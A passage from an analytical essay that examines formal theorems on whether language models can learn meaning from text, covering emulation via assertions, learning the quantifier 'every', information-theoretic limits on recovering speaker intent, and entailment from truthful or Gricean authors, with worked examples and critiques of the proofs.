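Merrill and colleagues extend the theorem to other relations, including entailment. For these, a single number is not enough, so the learner stores a table of how its expression relates to every string up to that point in the list. The table grows exponentially with the length of the expression. The procedure is therefore impractical for learning a language, and shows only that the information is available.

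The 5 that the learner ends up with is a place in a list, and it would be a 6 if the plus sign came before the digits. In a language with only T, F and "not", the learner can sort every expression into one of two piles without determining which pile is the true one, much like the octopus with "blick" and "dax". Merrill and colleagues accept this, and write that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the world, an ungrounded system cannot have it. They dispute the further claim that such a system couldn't even emulate understanding, which is false for transparent languages.

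### A class of languages that defeats every learner

For the negative result, Merrill and colleagues need languages in which context matters. They define a class called LEQ, with one language for each value of a number m, which can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, or infinity. A typical program looks like this:

```
def leq():
    return 100 < M
print(leq())
```

Here `M` has the value m, which the learner isn't told. Other programs replace 100 with a different number n, and each program has a second version whose last line is `print(True)`. `leq()` has the value True when n is less than m and False otherwise. The learner must produce representations from which δ can determine, for any n, whether `leq()` and `True` have the same value.

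Suppose the learner asks about n = 1, n = 10 and n = 100, and each time the oracle returns 1. The learner would get the same answers whether m were infinite or 101. But the two languages differ at n = 101, where `leq()` is True if m is infinite and False if m is 101. The learner could ask about n = 101 as well, but if the oracle returned 1 again, the learner still couldn't tell whether m was infinite or 102.

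The general proof of Theorem 2 follows the same lines. Suppose some μ and δ emulate the whole class, and μ runs on the language where m is infinite. It must finish its representations of `leq()` and `True`, so there is a largest n that it queries, called N. If μ runs instead on the language where m = N + 1, its first query gets the same answer as before, so its second query is the same too, and so on to the end. It therefore produces the same two representations in both languages. Given these representations and the context n = N + 1, δ returns the same verdict for both languages. But in that context `leq()` and `True` are equal in one language and unequal in the other, so the verdict is wrong for one of them.

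Merrill and colleagues call emulation in such cases uncomputable. In LEQ, though, more computing power would not help, because even a learner of unlimited intelligence would fail if it asked only finitely many questions.

The result depends on n having no upper limit. If n can't exceed 1,000, every m above 1,000 gives the same language, and binary search finds the cut-off, as Merrill and colleagues point out. The learner asks about 500 first, then 250 or 750, and halves the range each time. About ten questions are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

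The proof also depends on a single member of the class. Without the language where m is infinite, a learner can try n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the oracle returns 0, then search the last gap by halving. If m is a million, this takes 40 questions. The search always ends because m is finite. So the theorem doesn't show that context-dependence is hard to learn from assertions in general. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that a finite language can be emulatable even if it is not strongly transparent, because a learner can go through all the cases.

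### Whether grounding would help

Cheng and Cotterell (2026) prove another limit in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*. They interpret both their result and this earlier theorem as suggesting that the learner lacks grounding in something outside language. One way to test that interpretation is to give the learner some grounding and see whether it succeeds.

Suppose the learner can run LEQ programs on a computer, an ability Bender and Koller said their Java learner lacked. It runs the programs for n = 1, 10 and 100, and each prints True. It still can't tell whether m is 101 or infinite. The proof also works with "run" in place of "ask", so a learner who can execute any finite number of programs fails just as the text-only learner does, because finite evidence can't settle a question about infinitely many cases.

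The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* introduces this problem with an ornithologist who examines one raven after another to find out whether all ravens are black. However many black ravens turn up, the next one might be white. The ornithologist faces this problem despite having contact with the world.

Merrill and colleagues reply by comparing m to a cryptographic key. Grounded agents hold the key, so they can evaluate any program in the language, while an ungrounded learner lacks it and can't reconstruct it from assertions. This is a fair description of the two positions, and under it the formal claim that assertions alone don't supply m is true. But it doesn't explain how the grounded agents got the key. They can't have got it by running programs, so either someone told them or they read the definition of `M`.

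A text-only learner might be able to read that definition too. Ordinary Python code that uses `M` has to define it somewhere, in a line of text such as `M = float("inf")`, but LEQ contains no such line. This weakens the idea that the oracle is an upper bound on what text can provide. The oracle provides far more equalities than any real corpus, but a corpus also has definitions, comments and documentation, some of which state facts about infinitely many cases. Yao similarly observes that in a richer language someone can write that a program never halts, though a reader would have to understand words like "any" to learn from it. He suggests that the smallest useful starting point might be `assert` plus a few words of that kind.

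People manage with finite evidence partly because they favour some hypotheses over others. After a thousand Trues, most programmers would bet that m is infinite, or at least very large, whether they had run the programs or only read the assertions. An octopus with the preference for simple theories that Guerzhoy proposed would make the same bet. The bet can be wrong, so it doesn't satisfy the definition of emulation, but a learner without grounding can make it as well as a grounded one can.

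### Different rules for the learner

Some ban on consulting the oracle after seeing the context is necessary, because a single query would otherwise settle any case. Given n = 101, δ could query whether `leq()` equals `True` there and return the answer. This would work for every language, even though the learner had learned nothing. The ban is also realistic for a text-only model, which can't look for new assertions after training.

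The problem becomes much easier if the learner sees the context first and is forbidden only from asking about that context. For n = 101, it can ask about 100 and 102. If `leq()` is False at 100, it is also False at 101, and if it is True at 102, it is also True at 101. The two answers leave doubt only when m is exactly 101 or 102. So much of the difficulty comes from having to finish a representation that works in every context before knowing which one will come up.

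Emulation also requires μ to stop. E. Mark Gold, whose work in the 1960s began the mathematical study of language learning, used a weaker standard, which lets a learner keep revising its guess without a time limit as long as it eventually settles on the right one. LEQ is easy by that standard. The learner starts by guessing that m is infinite and asks about 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the oracle ever returns 0, the n in that question is m, and the learner switches its guess to that number. The learner ends up with the right guess whatever m is, although if m is infinite it can never confirm that its guess is final.

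That learner relies on the oracle to report failures, and real code contains few failing assertions. If the learner sees only the contexts where the assertion passes, a theorem Gold proved in 1967 applies. We show the learner examples from the m = 1 language until it guesses 1, as it must if it can learn that language. Then we add the next example, wait until it guesses 2, and continue in the same way for each larger m. The full stream is a valid sample of the language where m is infinite, yet the learner never stops changing its guess. With passing assertions alone, then, no learner is guaranteed to settle on the right guess for every m.

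Cheng and Cotterell recount that probability seemed to offer a way past Gold's result, because a learner could aim to match the pattern of what people say without identifying a grammar exactly. Dropping the demand for exactness also works here. Merrill and colleagues' definition permits no errors, and they leave an error-tolerant version to future work, but such a version is easy to work out for LEQ.

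Suppose that contexts turn up with fixed probabilities, perhaps with small n more common than large, and the learner sees t of them at random with the oracle's answers. It adopts a crude rule: `leq()` equals `True` up to the largest n where it has seen this hold, and not beyond. The rule goes wrong only on numbers above that n and below m. If its error rate is ε or more, then every sample must have missed a certain band of numbers just below m (or, if m is infinite, a band of very large ones) whose total probability is at least ε. The chance of that is at most

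(1 − ε)ᵗ

For an error rate of 1% and 300 samples, this comes to about 4.9%. So 300 random examples give the learner more than a 95% chance of being right more than 99% of the time, whatever m is. The rule never uses failed assertions, so it works just as well on 300 passing ones.

The guarantee covers only contexts like those in the sample. A learner that has seen only small numbers may do very badly on a program with a huge one, much as Michael's octopus would if bears suddenly became common. Still, a class of languages can be very easy to emulate well even when emulating it exactly is impossible.

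### What changed after the first version

The first version of the paper, which Merrill and colleagues posted on 22 April 2021, did not include LEQ. They replaced it two months later, noting "substantive changes", and this history shows how much depends on the definition of emulation.

The first version used a single language. Its programs ran a simulated computer from a starting state m for n steps, then printed whether it had halted. Each was paired with a program that printed `False`. Every program finished, since n was always finite. But δ received no context, so it had to decide from the representations alone whether "it has halted" and `False` agreed for every n. That means deciding whether the simulated computer ever halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in all cases.

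Two days after the paper appeared, Yao objected that people can't solve the halting problem either, so humans wouldn't count as emulating meaning. He found the proof "rather tricky than insightful". His objection was a good one, as an English example in the paper's first version shows. In it, a machine m runs for n steps and the last sentence is either "It halted" or "Zero equals one". An English speaker understands both sentences without knowing whether the machine will ever halt, so the test failed to separate knowing what a sentence means from knowing when it is true.

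In an appendix to the revised paper, Merrill and colleagues concede that their old definition could rule out emulation "even with perfect knowledge" of the language. The new definition gives δ the context, so δ only has to decide one case at a time. It also requires a single learner to work for a whole class of languages. Under this definition, the original example no longer rules out emulation, because δ can run both programs and compare the results. Any single language with computable denotations is now emulatable. A negative result therefore needs a class of languages that the learner can't tell apart, and LEQ provides one.

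### From programs to English

Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages. Their theorem concerns the worst case, so a learner fails even if it gets everything right except `leq()` at one value of n. Their denotation ⟦e | κ⟧ of an expression e also depends on no context beyond the surrounding text κ. It therefore leaves out what the speaker is pointing at, which determines the value of "that" in "Pass me that".

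They suspect that features like this would only make the learner's task harder, and that the negative result would still hold. This is plausible for exact emulation, since no amount of text reveals what somebody was pointing at. But being more complicated than LEQ doesn't by itself make English impossible to emulate. The proof needs two candidate languages that agree on everything the learner has checked but differ somewhere else, and someone would have to show that text doesn't rule out such pairs for English. Their abstract goes further than the theorem when it suggests that assertions "in code or language" don't provide enough signal to emulate meaning fully.

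Another appendix moves closer to natural language by letting denotations vary across possible worlds. Merrill and colleagues first imagine a single author who is unsure which of several worlds is the real one, and who asserts that two sentences agree only if they agree in all of them. They say that both theorems carry over, but the printed proof contains a mistake. It gives a sentence the value true if it holds in every world and false otherwise, and then assumes that two sentences with the same value must agree in each world. In the four-world example from earlier, "The slab is on the cart" and "It is raining" both get the value false, because neither holds in every world, yet they disagree in w₂, where the slab is on the cart and the weather is dry. The proof can be repaired by letting a sentence denote the set of worlds where it is true. Two sentences then have the same denotation exactly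 when they agree in every world, and both theorems do carry over.

The other model in the appendix is closer to a web corpus. It has many authors with different beliefs, and the oracle returns 1 if any of them would call the two expressions equal. Suppose there are two authors who both think "Zero equals one" is false, and at most one of them thinks "The bridge is closed" is true. At least one author then gives the two sentences the same truth value, so the oracle returns 1 whether or not anyone believes that the bridge is closed. A learner can't find out which is the case, even with infinitely many questions.

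Merrill and colleagues suggest that this may be a natural model of the text that language models train on. But it discards the information in text about how many authors would accept an equality. The oracle gives the same answer whether 95 authors in 100 would accept an equality or only one would, while a model trained to predict tokens would give the two equalities very different probabilities. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, later used such probabilities to prove a positive result about entailment.

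## Two other formal limits: unbounded quantifiers and missing context

Merrill and colleagues' theorem is about a learner who can question an oracle, but language models learn which strings are probable. Other researchers have looked for limits on this kind of learning. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, argue that such a model cannot learn the meaning of "every". Cheng and Cotterell give an upper bound on how often anyone can recover a speaker's intent from an utterance alone.

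### "Every" over an endless list

Asher and colleagues use strings to describe situations. The string "a₁ is blue, a₂ is blue, a₃ is not blue" describes three objects, and "Every object is blue" is false of them. An infinitely long string describes a world with infinitely many objects. On this account, someone who knows what "every" means can tell whether the sentence is true of the objects described by a string of any length.

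A model that couldn't learn the meaning of "every" would miss much more than that one word. Asher and colleagues point out that "always", "never", "if" and "because" also depend on it. So does entailment, which is a claim about every situation in which a sentence is true. They give the example of a robot told to tighten every screw on a door, where getting it mostly right is not enough.

Their definition of learning uses probabilities. Let h be the rule that separates the strings that fit the sentence from those that don't. Let μ₀(s | h) be the probability the model gives to a string s under that rule before training, and μ(s | h) the probability afterwards. The model has *effectively learned* h if there is a threshold α such that

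μ(s | h) > α > μ₀(s | h)

for every string that fits the rule and for no others.

Either of two assumptions then leads to the negative result. One is that the model's probabilities are *non-degenerate*, which means roughly that extending a string far enough makes its probability as small as one likes. Asher and colleagues say this is true of any model that calculates a string's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a list of blue objects has a probability above α and we keep adding blue objects, the list still fits "Every object is blue", but its probability eventually drops below α, so the model has not learned the rule. The other assumption, *maximum entropy*, is that the learner starts out treating all possible rules as equally likely.

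To extend the result to other concepts, Asher and colleagues use the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets of infinite strings by how complicated they are to define. The level they call the first contains properties that can always be decided from a finite part of the string, such as "the third object is blue". "Every object is blue" is just beyond that level, because one red object refutes it but no finite number of blue ones proves it. The reverse is true of "some object is blue". "Infinitely many objects are blue" is higher still, because no finite part of the string can prove or refute it. Asher and colleagues conclude that language models can learn only first-level properties, and only up to some length. They think this is probably enough for many nouns, adjectives and verbs.

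### A string's probability and a sentence's truth

The threshold is the weak point of this argument. Suppose a speaker who understands "every" perfectly is describing a world where every object is blue and each is randomly large or small. For 20 objects there are 2²⁰ equally likely descriptions, so each has a probability of about one in a million. With more objects the probability falls below any fixed threshold, so this speaker also fails the definition.

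If the sizes are left out and the objects are listed in order, only one list of each length fits the sentence. The probability of that list need not fall towards zero as the list gets longer, because multiplying probabilities guarantees only that the product never rises. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 1 − 1/(k + 1)² for the k-th object, the product stays above one half however long the list gets. A real network probably can't keep raising the probability in this way. If the probability stays at 99.99% for each object, the product drops below one half after about 6,900 objects.

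But even that number only measures how likely the model is to write out the whole list. Judging a list is a different task. If a model reads a list s and then answers "yes" or "no" to "Is every object blue?", the share of its probability that goes to "yes" is

P(s) P(yes | s) / [P(s) P(yes | s) + P(s) P(no | s)]

P(s) cancels, so it makes no difference how improbable the list was. The judgement can also be very simple. A program can start with "yes" and switch permanently to "no" at the first object that isn't blue. It needs one bit of memory and gives the right answer for every finite list.

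Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, draw much the same distinction, but use it to argue against the models. A model spreads its probability over every possible sentence, so "It is raining" and "It is not raining" together get much less than 1. A rational person's degrees of belief in the two must add up to 1. Asher and Bhar infer that a model whose assertions depend on string probabilities must make logical errors. However, the chances that a person will utter these two sentences don't add up to 1 either, and nobody treats those chances as the person's degrees of belief. It would be fairer to ask the model yes-or-no questions and test whether its answers are coherent.

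They also argue that a long enough chain of reasoning will almost surely go wrong. If each step had a 1% chance of error and nobody checked the work, a 100-step chain would be error-free only about 37% of the time. This is a reasonable worry about long proofs, but it also applies to proofs that people write.

Maximum entropy causes a different problem, because it prevents a learner from generalising to any new case, whatever the word. There are eight possible lists of three objects, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label each of them as fitting or not fitting a sentence. Suppose a learner starts with all 256 labellings equally likely and then sees the correct labels for seven of the lists. The two remaining labellings differ only on the eighth list, so the learner gives each answer a probability of one half. A human who started with no preference among rules would be unable to generalise either.

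Asher and colleagues deny that they have merely rediscovered the old problem of induction. They point out that their result also gives each model a finite length beyond which it cannot learn "every", even for finite lists. But this limit rests on the same definition and assumptions, and they acknowledge that they don't know what happens under other assumptions about learning. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) uses different assumptions about an idealised procedure for choosing transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models. It proves that any transformer the procedure keeps returning to computes the target function at every input length.

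The step from "every" to entailment is also doubtful. People recognise that "The slab is on the cart and it is raining" entails "It is raining" without checking infinitely many situations, because a short rule about "and" covers them all. Logicians define entailment over an infinite range of situations but establish particular entailments with finite proofs.

### Experiments with "every"

Asher and colleagues tested their prediction on several models. They first trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to answer questions about passages, then gave them descriptions such as "The car is blue. The house is red." and asked whether everything was blue. On ten descriptions of two objects each, BERT was right about all five in which everything was blue and wrong about all five in which something wasn't. RoBERTa was right about all nine descriptions in which everything was blue, but about only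 4 of the 53 in which something wasn't, and none of those 4 had more than four objects. In January 2023, ChatGPT answered that everything on a shirt was blue, although the description gave no colour for the hearts. These models handled "every" badly, but a theorem about unbounded lists isn't a good explanation for failures on two objects.

Later work by members of the same group points to more ordinary causes. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 11 to 40 numbers to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive. The transformers judged much longer sequences correctly as long as the numbers stayed within the training range. They failed when a sequence contained a single very large number, such as 70, even though they could still tell which individual numbers were positive.

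Naim and colleagues traced this failure to softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Softmax is exponential, so one very high score can take nearly all the weight, leaving the other numbers with almost no effect. Replacing softmax with another function substantially improved the results. The main obstacle in these small networks was therefore a component that engineers can change, rather than input length. Input length did cause two larger pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, to fail.

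Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, state the 2023 result more cautiously. They note that a learner can settle a universal claim with at most one change of mind by assuming it is true until a counterexample turns up, the same strategy that worked for LEQ. They now present the negative result as holding for models that give roughly equal probability to any two cases outside their training range. With that condition the theorem is close to a truism, since a model with no preference among unseen cases cannot prefer the right ones. Which models meet the condition is an empirical question.

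Their philosophical argument comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in their past use shows that they meant "plus". Kripke's puzzle was about a person, and Barman and colleagues accept that it applies to people. In their view, the difference is that other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model taking a test is checked against a fixed set of answers. That difference is real, but it isn't a difference between learning from text and learning through contact with the world, since someone who learns to add by counting apples has also counted only finitely many.

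Barman and colleagues' own experiments show how much a learner's built-in preferences matter. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. It then got 76% of new sums right within that range, but none with 21 or 22 digits. They trained it again with the same 20-digit limit, but added a position code that marks which column each digit belongs to. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92% within the range, from zero to 73% at 21 and 22 digits, and from zero to 34% at 23 and 24 digits. The code contains no procedure for carrying, but it gives the model a preference that a learner under maximum entropy would not have.

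In another test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 received the scanning rule for "every" in its instructions. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Since the model had the rule, missing information can't explain the collapse, so models of this kind do have trouble applying a rule many times.

### A ceiling on recovering intent

Cheng and Cotterell's result is the closest thing to a formal version of Bender and Koller's claim about communicative intent, and it requires neither infinite lists nor perfect success. It uses three random variables: M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance, and C is the context, which is everything else the speaker and listener share, including the physical scene, who they are and what they have already said. M and C here are unrelated to Bender and Koller's relations M and C.

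Uncertainty about M is its entropy, H(M), in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, and ten equally likely meanings have log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. H(M | U) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the listener knows the utterance, and H(M | U, C) is what remains once the listener knows the context too. The difference is what the context adds, and information theorists define it as the conditional mutual information:

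I(M; C | U) = H(M | U) − H(M | U, C)

Rearranging gives Cheng and Cotterell's decomposition:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Suppose the builder who shouts "Slab!" is equally likely to want a slab or to want someone to jump aside. The word alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which is meant. Seeing whether a slab has slipped from the hoist removes that uncertainty, so the context supplies the whole bit.

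The limit on guessing comes from an inequality that the information theorist Robert Fano proved. Suppose a system turns the utterance into some representation, such as a language model's internal vectors, and a decoder guesses the meaning from that. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, and let there be K possible meanings. Someone who knows the guess can be uncertain about two things. One is whether it is right, which is worth at most H₂(p) bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The other matters only when the guess is wrong, and is which of the remaining K − 1 meanings is correct. That is worth at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The guess depends only on the utterance, so it can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. Together these facts give

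H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(K − 1)

or, solved for the chance of success,

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(K − 1)

With ten equally likely meanings and 2 bits unresolved, the largest p that satisfies this is about 0.66. Cheng and Cotterell stress that this upper limit applies to any system that reads only the utterance, even a perfect learner with infinite data.

The ceiling is not always reachable. Suppose 40% of utterances identify one of the ten meanings exactly and the rest reveal nothing. On average, almost exactly 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the formula again gives a ceiling of about 0.66. But a listener can at best get the 40% right and guess among the ten meanings for the rest, which gives an accuracy of 0.46.

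### What the experiments measured

This example is one of six artificial languages that Cheng and Cotterell built, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. In every language, the context and symbol together determined the meaning, but how much the symbol revealed by itself ranged from nothing to everything. Cheng and Cotterell trained small neural networks to guess the meaning from the symbol alone. The best networks always stayed below the upper bound, and did better as the symbols revealed more. Since the bound is proven, this mainly confirms that the calculations were right.

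Cheng and Cotterell then turned to Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out a pronoun that is clear from the situation. For example, someone can ask a friend the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" without a word for "you". They took 904,996 short television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either expressed or, in 20.3% of cases, dropped. The task was to say which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant.

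They used six models of 2 to 14 billion parameters: three text models and three vision-language models, which also learn from images. They trained decoders on every layer of each model, using a sample of 50,000 subtitles, and compared the best results with a calculated ceiling of about 0.93. A simple baseline that copied the pronoun if it was there and guessed "I" if it wasn't scored 0.85, and none of the models did much better.

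Most of that score comes from copying the pronouns that were not dropped. The baseline's 0.85 implies that guessing "I" was right for only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns, which are the cases that matter. The ceiling is also hard to interpret, because Cheng and Cotterell seem to have calculated it as if each utterance were one of thirteen forms (the twelve pronouns and a gap). A reader who saw only those forms could do no better than copy the pronoun when there was one and always make the same guess for a gap. But the models saw whole sentences, and a question about chewing gum might well suggest "you", so the true ceiling could be higher than 0.93.

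Cheng and Cotterell's second test used a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. The speaker describes one chip, for example as "Darkish red", and the listener tries to click on it. They kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, and trained decoders to place the colour in a three-dimensional colour space, with sides of length 1, using the description but not the chips. A guess counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the right colour. They estimated a ceiling of 0.70 on accuracy, and all six models stayed below it.

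The colour ceiling has weaker support than the pronoun one. Cheng and Cotterell handle a continuous range of meanings by picking as many reference points as they can, each at least twice the tolerance away from the others, and assigning every meaning to its nearest point. They reason that a guess within the tolerance must have the same nearest reference point as the true meaning. This can be false when the true meaning is almost equally close to two reference points. For example, if the reference points are 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the tolerance is 0.5, and speakers' meanings are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, a listener who always guesses 0.5 is always close enough. But the nearest reference point is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which leaves 1 bit unresolved, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.77. The proof works if speakers mean only the reference points, but colour chips can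 lie anywhere in the range.

The 0.70 figure also depends on a classifier that uses the models' own features to estimate how much uncertainty a description leaves. A worse classifier would give a higher estimate of uncertainty, and so a lower ceiling.

### What this leaves of a limit on training

None of the six models received any context. The vision-language models had learned from images, but they saw no scene from the programme and no colour chips during the test. They did about as well as the text models, which is unsurprising without that context and doesn't show whether learning from images helps with meaning.

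People would face the same limit. A native Mandarin speaker who reads one subtitle without context may not know who is meant either, and nobody would conclude that she hasn't learned the language. Cheng and Cotterell infer limits on learning from limits on representation, on the principle that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn". But the subtitle doesn't represent everything its reader knows. She may know the standing meaning of every word in it and lack only the speaker's intent on that occasion.

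A language model also usually reads more than one line. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so their ceiling excludes exactly the text that a model uses to interpret the next sentence. For a fairer ceiling, one can split C into T, the earlier text, and W, everything that nobody wrote down. The uncertainty that remains for a reader of the text is

H(M | U, T) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; W | U, T)

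If earlier text supplied 1.5 of the 2 missing bits in the ten-meaning example, the ceiling would rise from 0.66 to about 0.94. The last term is the real limit on a text-only reader, and it is surely above zero, since people point at things without describing them. Cheng and Cotterell didn't measure it, but they suggest studying how much added context helps. One could estimate the term by giving some people the preceding subtitles and others the whole scene, then comparing how often each group identifies the missing pronoun.

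In one respect their test is too generous to a text-only learner, because they trained the decoders on utterances with the intended meanings attached, which text alone doesn't provide. In the example of the octopus that hears "blick" and "dax", someone who knows the code can guess the weather from a single word with 80% accuracy, and after two days of "blick" in a row can be 92% sure that it is wet. An octopus that matched each word to the wrong weather would be right only 20% of the time from a single word, even though the best possible accuracy would still be 80%.

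### What each proof assumes

A comparison of the three results' assumptions casts doubt on the idea that grounding is the missing ingredient throughout.

| Result | What the learner has | What counts as success | What produces the failure | Would contact with the world help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | True answers to finitely many questions about equality | Being right in every context | Two languages agree on everything the learner has checked | Not if the learner can run only finitely many programs |
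| Asher and colleagues | Finite strings | One probability threshold that picks out exactly the strings that fit | Long strings become improbable, or the learner starts with no preference among rules | No |
| Cheng and Cotterell | One utterance, and a decoder that has seen the right answers for others | A guess that matches the speaker's intent | The reader has no context | Yes, if the reader can observe the situation at the time |

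Contact with the world would remove only one of these limits, Cheng and Cotterell's, and only if it came while the listener was interpreting the utterance. Having seen a thousand building sites doesn't tell anyone whether this particular slab has slipped. Showing a limit on learning from text requires a different kind of case, in which text permanently leaves open something that experience would settle. The octopus's confusion about "blick" is such a case, since one wet afternoon on the island would probably resolve it.

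## The argument that truthful, informative speakers leave entailment in text

People usually write things they believe and try to tell their readers something new. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a much more natural continuation because it fits the first sentence and adds information. The meanings of sentences therefore affect which ones occur together, so a model that predicts text well might have to learn something about those meanings.

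William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen used the cat example in a 2022 conference talk, but the idea is older. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill, Wu and colleagues trace it to Zellig Harris, who argued in 1954 that linguists could build a theory of meaning from data on which sentences occur together. They also credit two 2020 replies to Bender and Koller, one by the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts and one by Julian Michael.

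According to *Chris Potts*, a later interview by Luohan Academy, Potts wrote that "we have no reason to think that language models cannot" achieve understanding. In the interview he went further, saying models were "on the road to true understanding". But by then the best models had also learned from human ratings, which Potts said took them far beyond learning from unlabelled data.

Michael was mostly thinking of programmers' assertions, but *To Dissect an Octopus* also contains a version of the argument closer to the cat example. A model that had learned how rarely people state the obvious might need some record of the obvious facts to leave them out.

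### Authors who only tell the truth

In 2022, Merrill and colleagues turned the idea into theorems. They represent an author's beliefs as a possible world w. A language model never sees w. It sees texts by many authors, so the most it can learn is an average over their worlds:

p(z) = Σ p(w) p(z | w)

Here z is a sequence of sentences, and p(z) is the probability that a text begins with it. An ideal language model has learned these probabilities exactly.

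Their simplest authors are *uniformly truthful*. Such an author picks each sentence at random from all those that are true in the author's world, and repeats are allowed. Stopping is always one of the options. If there are n(w) options in world w, the author writes x and then y with probability 1/n(w)² if both are true there, and never otherwise. For these authors, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

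Suppose half of all authors have one cat and half have two. Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat", meaning at least one.

| | One cat | Two cats |
|---|---|---|
| x: "I have two cats" | false | true |
| y: "I have a cat" | true | true |
| Stopping | available | available |
| Number of options | 2 | 3 |

Only authors with two cats can write x, and they choose each option a third of the time. So p(xy) = ½ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/18, and p(xx) is also 1/18, so x entails y. The value of p(yx) is again 1/18, but both kinds of author can write y twice, so p(yy) = ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1/9 = 13/72. These differ, so y doesn't entail x.

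The proof subtracts p(xy) from p(xx). The difference is the sum of p(w)/n(w)² over all worlds where x is true and y is false. Every term is positive, so the difference is zero only if no such worlds exist, which means that x entails y.

Since w is what an author believes, the argument doesn't require those beliefs to be true. It would work just as well for a corpus full of sincere mistakes, provided that each author's beliefs are consistent.

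The test fails if authors prefer some true sentences over others. Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat", and suppose authors with two cats are twice as likely to write x as to write y, and equally likely to write y or stop. Then p(xx) is 1/8 and p(xy) is 1/16, so the test gives the wrong result that x doesn't entail y. People have many such preferences. They also can't choose uniformly among the sentences of a real language, because there are infinitely many.

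The original idea was that speakers avoid both contradiction and redundancy, but these authors avoid only contradiction. After "I have two cats", they are as likely to write "I have a cat" as any other sentence consistent with it.

### Authors who also try to be informative

The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill and colleagues' *Gricean speaker* is a mathematical version of this. Having written x, a speaker in world w writes y with a probability proportional to

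exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y))

The term I(y | x; w) is the information that y adds for a listener who has already heard x. It measures how much y raises the log probability that the listener gives to the speaker's world. The cost c(y) could be the length of the sentence, and α sets how heavily the speaker weighs information against cost.

Their theorem is that, for Gricean speakers, x entails y exactly when

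p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The dollar sign marks the end of a text, so p(x$) is the probability of a text containing only x. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. A listener learns nothing from a repeated sentence, so the right side depends only on how much effort y takes to produce. The equation therefore holds when y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

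Suppose, for example, that every author has one cat, which is equally likely to be orange or black. An author can write "I have a cat", "I have an orange cat" or "I have a black cat". The listener initially considers both colours equally likely and rules out whatever contradicts what the author has written. To keep the numbers simple, we use powers of 2 instead of exp and measure information in bits. The cost is 1 bit for each sentence and 0 for stopping, and α is 2.

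After writing "I have a cat", the owner of an orange cat gives a weight of 2^(2 × 1 − 1) = 2 to adding "I have an orange cat" and 1 to stopping. Owners of black cats never write that their cat is orange, so across the whole corpus, adding "I have an orange cat" is as common as stopping, and the left side of the equation is 1. Repeating "I have an orange cat" has a weight of ½, so the right side is ½. The sides differ, as they should, because "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have an orange cat". In the reverse direction, both sides are ½, as they should be, because "I have an orange cat" entails "I have a cat".

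If α is 1, the owner of an orange cat gives a weight of only 1 to mentioning the colour, and the left side falls to ½. The equation then holds, so the test gives the wrong result that having a cat entails having an orange one. If α is below 1, the left side is less than the right.

The printed proof misses such cases because it infers from two averages over worlds being equal that the quantities are equal in every world. A sentence can be extra likely in some worlds and impossible in others, and the two effects can cancel out in the average. According to the 2024 paper, an erratum to the 2022 paper acknowledges that a sentence that nearly contradicts x can also pass the test. In the cat example with α = 1, a sentence that is true half the time passes. The theorem is therefore reliable in only one direction, from x entailing y to the equation holding.

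### Whatever affects the probabilities

Merrill and colleagues also prove a much more general result, which doesn't depend on Grice. It applies to any relation between the denotations of sentences, such as entailment or contradiction. If any two ways of assigning denotations that disagree about the relation also give at least one text a different probability, then some rule determines the relation from the probabilities of texts. In principle, someone could list every possible assignment with the probabilities it leads to, and look for one that matches the corpus.

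The proof is non-constructive, meaning it shows that a rule exists without specifying the rule. The rule might be impossibly slow to apply, and there might be no program that can carry it out. Merrill and colleagues still conclude that ideal language models fully encode all semantic relations, because hardly anyone doubts that meaning affects what people say.

This conclusion also requires the reader to know how meanings give rise to text, a process the theorem assumes is fixed. In the cat example, the same pair of sentences can score above, at or below zero depending on α, which measures how much authors care about being informative. A reader who doesn't know α can't tell what a given score means. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that a correct theory of how people use language is already a substantial starting point. One could answer that the theory is quite general and contains no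 information about cats or about which sentence means what.

### The price in data

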